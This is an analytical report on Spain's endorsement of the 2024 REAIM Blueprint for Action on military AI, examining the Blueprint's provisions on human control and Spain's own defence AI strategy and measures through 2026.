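# Spain and the 2024 Seoul Blueprint for Action on military AI

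## What Spain signed in The Hague and Seoul

Spain endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding text on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) that came out of a summit in Seoul in September 2024. It hosted the next summit in the series in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The series, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023.

### What REAIM is

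According to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2024), the Dutch government started REAIM as a platform for "all stakeholders" to discuss the opportunities and risks of military AI. Companies, universities and civil society groups therefore attend alongside ministers and diplomats. South Korea co-hosted the first summit with the Netherlands, and both governments have remained central to the series. *Spain will host an international summit* (2025), the announcement by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the third summit as organised in coordination with both.

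The founders were responding to a gap in the existing talks. For about a decade, governments' talks on military AI had focused mainly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Those talks take place under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe how the debate widened from 2023 to other military uses, such as targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Many of these uses involve decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions, such as targets, to a human commander. Talks confined to autonomous weapons can miss these systems because they do not fire weapons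 themselves, even where their recommendations influence who is attacked. Reports of AI use in Gaza and Ukraine made the issue more urgent.

The wider subject of military AI also had no obvious UN forum. According to the UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly did not take it up until 2024, and earlier discussions took place in smaller groups of states outside the UN. REAIM was one of these.

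Endorsing a REAIM text is a public statement of support that creates no legal duty and needs no ratification. Spain's binding obligations come from other sources, above all international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which limits whom and what may be attacked and by what means. That law applies to Spain whether or not it endorses a REAIM text. The practical effect of endorsement is political, because parliaments, allies and critics can compare the government's later conduct with a published standard.

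### The Call to Action of February 2023

The summit in The Hague produced a short, legally non-binding text, the Call to Action. Its signatories agreed to develop and use military AI in line with their international legal obligations and without undermining international security, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*.

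The Government of the Netherlands published a list of the 57 endorsers of the Hague document. The list includes Spain, China and the United States, but not Russia, India or Israel. It is good evidence of Spain's endorsement because it comes from the host government rather than from Madrid.

The first summit also led to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a body of experts set up to advise governments. The commission published its guidance report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

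### The Seoul summit of September 2024

South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The South Korean Foreign Ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 ministerial-level officials, according to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a reprint of a Korea Herald article.

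Much of the programme was a conference, with three plenary panels, 47 breakout sessions and an exhibition by Korean companies. The governments' part came on the second day, when Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired a ministerial roundtable with representatives from over 90 states, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). They exchanged national views on priorities, concerns and the prospects for cooperation. At the closing session that followed, the Blueprint for Action became the summit's outcome document with the support of 61 states.

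The Blueprint has 20 paragraphs on AI and international security, responsible use and future governance. *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024) presents it as the "collective answer" to the Call to Action. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first summit had been more about a shared understanding and that the second was moving towards action. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research called the Blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that going too fast carried a high risk that many countries would not want to engage.

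About 30 states sent a government representative to Seoul but did not support the text, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. China, the most prominent of them, took part in the ministerial roundtable but declined to endorse the text, although it had endorsed the Call to Action 19 months earlier. India and Israel also attended without endorsing it. The organisers did not invite Russia, excluding it for the second summit in a row amid condemnation of its invasion of Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024).

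Sixty-one states endorsed the Blueprint on the day itself. Palayer and Bruun, writing in 2025, put the number at 63. They do not explain the difference, but late endorsements would account for it.

### How Spain's endorsement is documented

China backed the Hague text but not the Blueprint, while Ukraine and Pakistan backed the Blueprint but are not on the Dutch list of 2023. Spain's support in The Hague therefore does not establish that it endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul, and there is less evidence for the Seoul endorsement than for the earlier one.

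South Korea's outcome statement gives the number of supporting states but doesn't name them. According to Daum News, the Foreign Ministry in Seoul named nine to the press: France, Japan, Pakistan, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea itself. Spain's absence from these nine is weak evidence that it did not endorse the document, because the ministry offered them as examples from a group of 61. No official list naming Spain has been found, nor any record of who represented Spain in Seoul or of a speech by a Spanish delegate there. For the A Coruña summit, the host did publish the names of the endorsing states, in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

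In April 2025 Spain sent the UN a paper on military AI and its own defence policy in this field, *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar y sus implicaciones* (Government of Spain, 2025). In it, Spain refers to its "adhesión" to the Call to Action and to the "Plan de Acción" presented at the 2024 summit, its Spanish name for the Blueprint. Towards the end Spain goes a little further and writes that it "asume y hace suyos los principios" of both texts, meaning that it accepts their principles and makes them its own.

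In treaty law, "adhesión" is the Spanish term for accession, the formal act by which a state joins a treaty. Neither REAIM text is a treaty, so here the word can only mean political support. Spain adopts the *principles* of the two texts as its own, which is a broad commitment that leaves open how it would carry out any particular paragraph.

Spain's own account of its endorsement is largely reliable. It appears in a formal communication to the UN on this subject, in which Spain also presented itself as host of the next summit. The Netherlands and South Korea were by then working with Spain on the summit series and could easily have spotted a false claim. The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025) shows the three governments hosting a consultation together in Seoul in May 2025. However, Spain does not specify when it endorsed the Blueprint,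 so the paper establishes only that it had done so by April 2025, not that it was one of the 61 endorsers on 10 September 2024.

### Resolution 79/239 and the move to the UN

Spain wrote that paper because the General Assembly had asked for it. Even before the Seoul summit opened, South Korea had intended to take the subject to the UN that autumn. It and the Netherlands submitted the first draft resolution on military AI to come before the Assembly. In *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (2024), the Dutch government explained that it wanted better global agreements and pointed to unsettled questions, such as who is responsible when AI makes a mistake and how to avoid a new arms race.

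The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI, encourages states to share good practice, and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. The request excludes lethal autonomous weapons, which already had their own process. The resolution sets no rules of its own for the use of AI in war. Palayer and Bruun think it carries the spirit of the Blueprint over to the UN, but note that it doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction.

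Spain both co-sponsored the resolution and voted for it. The 22 states on the face of the draft do not include Spain, but it is one of 43 additional sponsors in the UN's catalogue entry for the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). There were two votes:

- On 6 November 2024 the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, as reported in the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.
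- On 24 December 2024 the full Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The roll-call of the UN General Assembly shows Spain in favour.

Russia and North Korea cast the two votes against on both occasions. Russia objected, among other things, that the text would fragment existing processes and that it reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states. China, India and Israel voted in favour in December, three months after declining to support the Blueprint. Voting for the resolution was clearly easier than endorsing the Blueprint in Seoul, so Spain's vote alone is weak evidence of its position, though its co-sponsorship is somewhat stronger evidence.

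The UN Secretary-General published the results in June 2025 in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). He had received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) that a similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024 drew submissions from 73 states. They suggest that governments have more developed positions on that older subject.

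Spain also co-sponsored a second resolution, 80/58, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it, although both had supported the 2024 text. The resolution provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

### Other declarations on military AI

In its UN paper, Spain also mentions other international commitments ("otros compromisos internacionales") on the responsible use of AI, but does not name them. Two declarations are obvious candidates, but it is unconfirmed whether Spain signed either.

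The first is the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The United States launched it at the summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023 as a separate text from the Call to Action, also non-binding. It provides that military AI must comply with international law and that its use must remain within a responsible human chain of command. Support was limited at first, and the United States revised the text, dropping a reference to nuclear command and control that had put some states off. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Palayer and Bruun count 58 at the end of 2024 but do not name them, so the figure does not show whether Spain had joined.

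The second is the declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems, from the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The same summit produced a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky* reports 60 signatories for that statement, not for the weapons declaration. The paper Spain sent to the UN two months after the summit does not mention the weapons declaration by name.

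Spain's position is easier to trace in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In August 2025 it joined ten other European states, including France, Germany and Italy, in a working paper on the "human element". Bruun and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on the context of use. In September 2025 Spain was one of 42 states that declared themselves ready, in a joint statement delivered by Brazil, to move towards negotiations on a new instrument. The statement left open whether that instrument should be legally binding.

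## What the Blueprint says on human control and governance

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has a short preamble and 20 numbered paragraphs in three parts. Each paragraph completes the same opening, "we invite all stakeholders", with a verb such as "affirm", "recognize" or "commit". These verbs largely determine how much a government takes on by endorsing the text.

| Opening verb | Paragraphs | Main subjects |
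|---|---|---|
| Affirm | 1, 7 | Peace and stability; compliance with international law |
| Recognise | 2, 3, 4, 13, 18 | Benefits, risks and high-impact uses; shared understanding; flexibility |
| Stress, underscore, emphasise | 5, 6, 8, 12, 14, 15 | Nuclear weapons; misuse; national rules; innovation; inclusive discussion; capacity-building |
| Acknowledge, note | 9, 17, 19 | Principles of responsible use; data; other forums |
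| Encourage | 11 | Legal review and confidence-building |
| Commit | 10, 16, 20 | Discussion of safeguards; cooperation on capacity-building; continued dialogue |

The Blueprint uses "commit", the strongest of these verbs, only for dialogue and cooperation, and even there it only invites stakeholders to commit. It introduces the provisions on human control with "stress" and "acknowledge". The word "must" appears twice, in paragraphs 7 and 9(b), both times about complying with law that already binds states.

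### Peace and security (paragraphs 1 to 6)

Most of the first part describes military AI without regulating it. Paragraph 2 lists possible benefits, such as greater precision and better protection of civilians. Paragraph 3 lists risks, from design flaws and biased data to escalation and an arms race. Paragraph 4 names uses that may "deserve particular policy attention": AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber, electronic and information warfare. This list covers more than the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Paragraph 6 concerns controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors".

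The Blueprint's firmest language on human control is in paragraph 5, which calls it "especially crucial" to maintain "human control and involvement" for every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the principle beyond the launch order itself, plausibly to an AI system that analyses early-warning data for a head of government.

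The United States, the United Kingdom and France had used the same formula in a joint paper of August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. All five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted some version of the principle, but they have no agreed definitions or guidelines for applying it to AI tools. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) finds that governance in this field centres on keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that a system cannot complete an action until a person approves it.

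China declined to endorse the Blueprint, but two months later its president affirmed with the US president that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is narrower than paragraph 5 because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. Spain has no nuclear weapons, so its support for paragraph 5 is a diplomatic position that changes nothing in its own forces. REAIM's 2026 Pathways to Action has no equivalent clause.

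### Human responsibility and involvement (paragraphs 7 and 9)

Under paragraph 7, military AI must comply with international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law where they apply. Paragraph 9 adds six principles that endorsers "acknowledge". Military AI should be ethical and human-centric (9(a)), its use must be lawful (9(b)), and it needs safeguards against malfunction, unintended consequences and bias (9(d)). Paragraphs 9(c), 9(e) and 9(f) deal with the people who build and use the systems.

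Under 9(c), humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". This principle has no qualifier such as "appropriate". It rules out the defence that the system, rather than a person, made the decision, but it does not identify the responsible person, who could be the operator, the commander, the official who approved the purchase or the engineer who trained the model. A state could accept 9(c) in full and still find nobody to hold to account after a mistaken strike if each of these people had acted reasonably on what they knew.

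Paragraph 9(e) is the Blueprint's main provision on human control outside the nuclear field. It calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI. For the use of force, this includes "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control". The Blueprint gives no criteria for what is "appropriate". The wording on force is also indirect, since a training course or a page in a manual could be a measure that relates to judgement and control. Paragraph 5 uses plainer wording, referring to maintaining "human control" without a qualifier.

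Under 9(f), "relevant personnel" should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what the systems produce. Tracing an output means following it back to the data and steps behind it, which is often difficult with machine learning. The Blueprint appears to recognise this difficulty, adding that efforts to improve explainability and traceability "need to continue". It does not define "relevant personnel", which could mean the officer who acts on a recommendation or only the technical staff who maintain the system.

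### National rules, testing and legal review (paragraphs 8 and 10 to 12)

Paragraph 8 stresses the importance of national strategies, principles, standards, policies and, "as appropriate", legislation. "Stresses" is a weak verb, but outsiders can check this provision more easily than most because they can see whether a defence ministry has published a strategy. Spain adopted one in 2023, before the Seoul summit.

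Paragraph 10, the most practical passage in the Blueprint, lists measures including rigorous testing and evaluation, verification and accreditation, national oversight, continuous monitoring, training and clear accountability frameworks. Endorsers commit only to further discussion and dialogue on developing such measures, so a government could meet this commitment by attending meetings, without testing any systems. Common testing standards would be hard to agree on in any case. In *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore warns that militaries may each test in their own isolated way. He considers complete consensus unrealistic and recommends building on standards that already have wider acceptance.

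Paragraph 11 encourages effective procedures for legal review, in which a state checks that a weapon or method of warfare would be lawful to use before adopting it. It also encourages confidence-building measures, risk reduction and the exchange of good practice between states. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review new weapons, so for them the call for legal review encourages something they must already do. Harjani points out in RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that few countries have the capacity for such reviews and that the protocol lays down no method. AI makes review harder because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable object like a missile, so an army that reviews every new missile may not think to review a planning tool.

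Paragraph 12 states that work on responsible AI "can be taken in parallel" with military research, development, experimentation and innovation, and does not "hamper" them. The text does not make clear whether this is only a reassurance that the two are compatible or also a limit on how far safeguards can slow a programme down. If it is a limit, a ministry could cite paragraph 12 against the rigorous testing listed in paragraph 10.

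### Future governance (paragraphs 13 to 20)

The last part is mainly about how the discussion should continue. Paragraphs 13 to 16 cover a shared understanding of the technology, open and inclusive talks, and help for developing countries to take part in them. Paragraph 18 recognises the need for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that can keep pace with technical change. Flexibility is practical because a rule that fits today's systems may fit the next generation badly, but a government that dislikes a proposed rule could also use the phrase to argue against it.

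On data, paragraph 17 does little more than acknowledge that states and others need to further discuss "adequate data governance mechanisms", covering everything from collection to deletion. Harjani considers the subject important but sees an obstacle, because military data sets are sensitive and governments have no incentive to open them to outside scrutiny.

Paragraph 19 places the Blueprint among other initiatives, including the US-led Political Declaration, the UN Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament and the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It describes these efforts as complementary and does not affect their discussions. Endorsing "appropriate human involvement" therefore did not prevent Spain from supporting stricter wording in Geneva.

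Paragraph 20 ends the list with a commitment to continued dialogue and calls responsible military AI "a task of generations". None of the 20 paragraphs contains a deadline, a reporting duty or a definition of a key term.

### Example: one minute to approve a target

A decision-support system combines drone footage with intercepted calls, marks a building as an enemy command post and recommends a strike. An officer has one minute to approve or reject the recommendation.

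Armed forces already use similar systems. *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), an article by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, mentions Israel's use in Gaza of a system that suggested human targets, and US use of such tools in Iraq and Syria.

Paragraph 4 of the Blueprint names decision-support systems as a possible high-impact use. Paragraphs 7 and 9(b) require compliance with the law, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN that this duty falls on the humans who use a system, not on the system. Article 36 (2016), a British organisation that shares its name with the legal-review provision, explains that those who plan or decide on an attack have to verify the target and, in certain circumstances, cancel the attack. Under 9(c), responsibility stays with the officer or others in the chain. The officer's involvement has to be "appropriate"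 under 9(e), and under 9(f) the officer, if counted as relevant personnel, should be able to understand and trace the recommendation.

These provisions leave the following questions undecided:

- whether one minute is enough, and whether the time should depend on the risk to civilians
- whether the officer must see the footage and the calls, or only the recommendation
- how many recommendations one officer may handle in an hour
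- what error rate is acceptable before the army withdraws the system
- who answers for a wrongful strike if the officer followed a procedure that was itself too fast.

A human is in the loop here because every strike needs approval, but this may not be much of a safeguard. The ICRC warns in *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* that the speed and scale of these systems might lead to "simple rubber-stamping". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion, makes this more likely. The word "trust" in 9(f) fits badly with that warning, since an officer can also trust a system too much.

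The Blueprint does not specify how much time appropriate human involvement requires, so a government that allows one minute and one that allows thirty could both claim to provide it. The later Pathways to Action does name some relevant factors, including training and fatigue.

### "Appropriate human involvement" and "meaningful human control"

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" with cases like this in mind. Its 2016 paper starts from two premises. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. The organisation then proposes four elements of control:

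- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene
- accountability, for the commander and for the wider system.

It applies the phrase to "individual attacks", so that a commander cannot cover a long series of strikes with one decision.

The Blueprint addresses reliability in 9(d), understanding in 9(f) and accountability in 9(c), but it has no counterpart to timely judgement over each attack. "Involvement" is also a weaker term than "control". An engineer who sets a system's limits months in advance is involved in its use but does not control what it does when it is used. There is a reason for the broader term, since the Blueprint also covers logistics, training and intelligence, where there is often no attack to control. But that does not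 explain the loose wording on the use of force.

The choice of adjective probably matters less. Article 36 prefers "meaningful" because it is general and does not depend on context, but accepts that "appropriate" or "sufficient" could serve the same purpose. It also accepts that any of these words stays vague until states define the control they mean. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia opposes the use of "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases in international agreements because they lack a clear legal definition.

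The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" has gained ground as a compromise in Geneva. A group of states noted "growing convergence" around it in a CCW working paper (2025), and the experts' draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), includes it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the choice between this phrase and "meaningful human control" as secondary to how the text characterises control, and calls for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. By that standard, the Blueprint's main weakness is that it gives no criteria for control, which a stronger adjective would not have fixed.

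Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs nevertheless says on its background page for the A Coruña summit that the Blueprint outlines principles to ensure "meaningful human control", a stronger phrase that does not appear in the Blueprint. The same page lists "appropriate human judgment and control" among the principles of the first two summits, which is closer to the wording of 9(e) but still stronger. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept to "appropriate human involvement" in its own summary.

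The Spanish wording is probably a loose paraphrase, since the page uses both phrases without distinguishing them. It is not evidence of what Spain endorsed, but it is a public statement by the ministry, and critics could fairly ask the Spanish government whether it accepts the stricter standard.

### Criticism and defence of a non-binding text

Harjani regards the Blueprint as a step forward and accepts that a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all. He criticizes the text for offering no guidance on implementation and having no resources or institution to support it. He suggests working groups led by the summit's five co-hosts, a larger role for the Global Commission with funding from endorsing states, and permanent regional consultations. A non-binding process could include all of these, so the difficulty of agreeing a treaty does not rebut his criticism.

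Stop Killer Robots rejects the non-binding approach. Before the Seoul summit, it called for legally binding prohibitions and regulations and objected to the prominence of military AI companies at the event. In a press release for the A Coruña summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) added that neither earlier REAIM text contained binding rules or described new legal safeguards as necessary. This is true of the Blueprint. Experts cited by The Japan Times (2024) warned that nothing guarantees compliance, given the military advantages of AI.

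The organisers defend the text as a beginning. Cho called it a foundation and promised that work would turn to implementation measures. What happened at the summit partly supports Persi Paoli's warning that haste would put countries off. Brianna Rosen, a former US government official, writes in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) that the principles reflect the "lowest common denominator" of agreement, yet many of the governments present did not endorse even these. The Dutch defence minister told Lee that "we will never have the whole world on board".

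Rosen also makes a practical case for non-binding instruments. She thinks the experience of drone warfare suggests that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better than law. They would work only if governments wrote them and trained their forces to follow them, which the Blueprint does not oblige governments to do.

Binding rules have proved hard to obtain even on autonomous weapons alone. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented the CCW's members from opening treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the proposal. The members instead agreed to spend two years working on an instrument whose legal force they will decide later.

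Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. This suggests that, at least on autonomous weapons, Persi Paoli's concern applies more to a few powerful countries than to most others. A treaty limited to those weapons would still not cover a decision-support system that leaves final approval to an officer.

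## Spain's own rules for military AI, 2023 to 2026

Spain adopted its main rules on military AI, written by the Ministry of Defence, in July 2023, 14 months before the Seoul summit. They cover many of the same topics as the Blueprint. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, which makes the ministry's rules more important.

### The 2023 Strategy

The Strategy is a resolution of the Secretary of State for Defence, so it is an internal rule of the ministry and not an act of parliament. Lieutenant General Millán Martínez (2025) heads CESTIC, the ministry's centre for information systems. In *Conferencia inaugural*, a lecture to a legal seminar, he explains that the Strategy guides how the ministry acquires, develops and uses AI, and that it took account of an ethical study led by CESEDEN, the ministry's centre for defence studies.

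Spain set out the Strategy's seven principles in the paper it sent to the UN in April 2025, *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*:

- **Legality:** AI must comply with the Spanish and international law that applies to it. The principle names humanitarian law and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.
- **Human responsibility and accountability:** any development or use of AI must allow clear human oversight, so that the ministry can establish who is responsible.
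- **Intelligibility and traceability:** relevant personnel must be able to understand the applications, and the methods, sources and procedures behind them must be open to audit.
- **Reliability and transparency:** each application needs an explicit, well-defined and limited use, with testing for that use throughout its life.
- **Governability:** the ministry must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch a system off if it behaves unexpectedly.
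- **Bias mitigation:** the ministry will take all necessary measures to minimise errors and subjective bias.
- **Privacy:** AI must respect personal privacy from the design stage onwards.

The principle of governability is more specific than paragraph 9(d) of the Blueprint, which asks for safeguards but does not mention an off switch. Under the rule on limited uses, if the ministry approved a tool for planning supply convoys, a unit that wanted to select targets with it would need a new definition of its use and new tests. On intelligibility, neither the Strategy nor paragraph 9(f) defines "relevant personnel".

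Six of the seven principles come from NATO's principles of responsible use, and Spain added the seventh, privacy. Spain told the UN that its principles are in line with NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which the alliance revised in 2024. No matching revision of the Spanish text has been found. *Ética del uso de la IA en operaciones en el dominio cognitivo* (2026), a paper from ACAMI, Spain's academy of military sciences and arts, also treats the NATO principles as the main reference for military AI and notes that they closely resemble those of the US Department of Defense.

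The Strategy has four pillars: data management, infrastructure, research and innovation, and the training, recruitment and retention of staff. Only the last directly concerns human control. Spain wants operators to understand a system's limits and be able to intervene when its behaviour deviates.

According to Millán, the Strategy also explicitly bars lethal autonomous systems from Spain's arsenal. This would be the firmest limit in Spain's rules, but Spain did not mention it in its May 2024 and April 2025 papers summarising the Strategy for the UN. Its effect also depends on how lethal autonomous systems are defined. In a 2024 UN collection of national views, Russia proposed counting only fully autonomous systems that work without any operator involvement. Under a definition that narrow, the exclusion would rule out few weapons that Spain is likely to want.

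### The 2024 Vision and later documents

In March 2024 the defence staff issued its own document, the Vision of Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces. Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said in his speech at the A Coruña summit that the Vision had presented AI as an operational and strategic necessity. The text of the speech is in *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the ministry's magazine, Revista Española de Defensa.

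His reasons were mainly military. Sensors now produce more data than staff can handle unaided, and new technology can partly make up for shortages of equipment and, above all, personnel. He also wants Spain to develop its own systems so that it depends less on foreign ones. The armed forces want AI that improves situational awareness, decision-making and military capability, but always within a "strict control framework".

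The ministry announced its newest strategy, on defence technology and innovation, on 31 March 2026 (Ministerio de Defensa, *Estrategia de Tecnología e Innovación para la Defensa (ETID 2026)*, 2026). Its main areas include AI, unmanned systems, cyber defence and the integration of operations across domains, according to Revista Española de Defensa's *Fortalecer la industria de Defensa* (2026). The announcement lists five national policies with which the strategy is consistent, including the National Security Strategy and the Defence Industrial Strategy but not the 2023 AI Strategy.

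Spending has grown quickly as well. In April 2025 the government approved its *Plan Industrial y Tecnológico para la Seguridad y la Defensa* (Gobierno de España, 2025). *Real Decreto 150/2026* (BOE, 2026), which restructured the defence ministry, cites the plan in its preamble. Industry minister Jordi Hereu said that the government had launched 34 special modernisation programmes in 2025, worth more than €14.4 billion up to 2032. These figures cover armaments in general, and there is no published total for AI.

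Most of what Spain has published since the Strategy therefore concerns developing and paying for military technology, with much less about controlling it.

### Measures in force and in progress

In its UN paper, Spain describes some measures in the present tense, others in the future tense, and the rest with the phrase "se está trabajando" (work is under way). This wording is the best public guide to how far the ministry had got by April 2025.

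Spain presents the seven principles as already in force and says that risk assessment, audit and traceability are part of every stage of a system's life. Its staff take part in NATO's Data and AI Review Board and have circulated the alliance's good practices within the ministry, including a toolkit for turning the NATO principles into practical checks.

The planned measures include shut-off mechanisms, protocols for human control in every phase of deployment, and a demanding set of tests. The ministry will review each AI system outside the environment in which it learned its task. A model that recognises vehicles well in dry, open country, for example, may fail in snow or in a city. Further tests will subject the system to heavy load and changing scenarios to see how far it departs from permitted behaviour. Spain also says that constant audits will follow, but it has already described audits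 as current practice, so their status is unclear.

Several other items were still being prepared:

- a body of rules and good practices for the development and use of military AI
- effective human control over critical decisions in operations
- certification of AI systems by recognised bodies
- a guide to good practice, which "could be" the basis for a document covering the whole ministry.

No public document shows that the ministry has completed any of these four. It may have done so internally, and there are good reasons to keep test results secret. But a guide to good practice or the name of a certifying body would reveal little to an adversary, so secrecy explains their absence less well.

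### Comparison with the Blueprint

In the table below, "done" means a public document shows the measure in place. "Promised" means Spain has announced the measure or said that work is under way, but there is no public sign that it is complete. "Missing" means no public Spanish document on the measure has been found.

| Blueprint paragraph | Spanish measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8: national strategy and principles | 2023 Strategy | Done, before Seoul |
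| 8: more detailed standards and policies | Body of rules; guide to good practice | Promised |
| 9(a), 9(b): ethical and lawful use | Principle of legality | Done, as a principle |
| 9(c): human responsibility | Principle of human responsibility | Done, as a principle |
| 9(d): safeguards against malfunction and bias | Shut-off mechanisms; bias mitigation | Principles done, mechanisms promised |
| 9(e): appropriate human involvement | Clear human oversight; control protocols | Principle done, protocols promised |
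| 9(e): criteria for what is "appropriate" | None known | Missing |
| 9(f): understanding and tracing outputs | Principle of intelligibility; operator training | Principle done, extent of training unknown |
| 10: testing and evaluation | Tests outside the training environment | Promised |
| 10: verification and accreditation | Certification by recognised bodies | Promised |
| 10: oversight and monitoring | Audits throughout a system's life | Described as current, but no results public |
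| 11: legal review | No published procedure for AI | Missing |
| 11: exchange of good practice | Work with NATO's review board | Done |

Spain has done the most on paragraphs 8 and 9 of the Blueprint, which a government can largely meet by publishing principles. Paragraph 10 commits endorsers only to discuss safeguards such as testing, but Spain told the UN that it would carry them out.

CESTIC, part of the ministry, has a deputy director general for information security and AI, Soraya Artiles, who spoke at the A Coruña summit. Her post shows that a senior official is responsible for AI, but not that anyone independent of the programmes checks them.

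### Legal reviews of weapons

Additional Protocol I requires Spain to review new weapons. It is less clear whether Spain has a review procedure suited to AI, which may change with new data after the review or reach the armed forces as a software update.

Spain did not mention weapons reviews in its UN paper of April 2025. In March 2026 it published its first voluntary report on compliance with international humanitarian law, covering its legal framework, policies and strategies (Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores, *Spain publishes first voluntary report on compliance with international humanitarian law*, 2026). A description of a weapons review procedure would fit in such a report, but the announcement alone does not show that Spain has one for AI.

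Spain's public silence about weapons reviews is also weak evidence that it does not conduct them. The protocol does not oblige states to publish the results of their reviews, as Russia pointed out in its submission to the United Nations.

Millán Martínez comes close to discussing legal review in his lecture. He writes that states could discuss limits on the use of AI in a weapon system if it caused unnecessary suffering or had indiscriminate effects, which are among the questions a legal review has to answer. He also calls the behaviour of autonomous AI unpredictable for now, which makes it hard to ensure compliance with humanitarian law. This admission is notable because he heads the ministry's information systems, and it is a strong argument for a review method designed for AI.

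### How Spanish sources describe human control

Spanish officials agree that people must remain in control of military AI, but they describe that control in different ways. Within a single UN paper, Spain rules out "delegating the final decision" to machines in one passage and promises in another that critical decisions will not be delegated "exclusively" to AI.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A frigate's defence system detects twenty approaching drones, ranks them by threat and is technically able to fire on them by itself.

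- If machines may not take the **final decision**, an officer has to make the decision to fire. It is unclear whether one decision could cover all twenty drones.
- If critical decisions may not rest **exclusively** with AI, the officer could perhaps switch on an automatic mode and watch, ready to stop it. A person has then had a share in the decision, but has not approved each shot.
- With a **human in the loop**, in the usual sense, the system waits for approval before it fires.
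- With **clear human oversight**, the wording of the 2023 Strategy, the officer must be able to supervise the system. The text does not require approval in advance.

The two formulas in the UN paper are compatible if AI may contribute to a critical decision and a person then takes the final step. Spain probably meant this, since the stricter sentence would otherwise have no purpose. But "exclusively" also allows a looser reading, and Spain defines neither "critical" nor "final".

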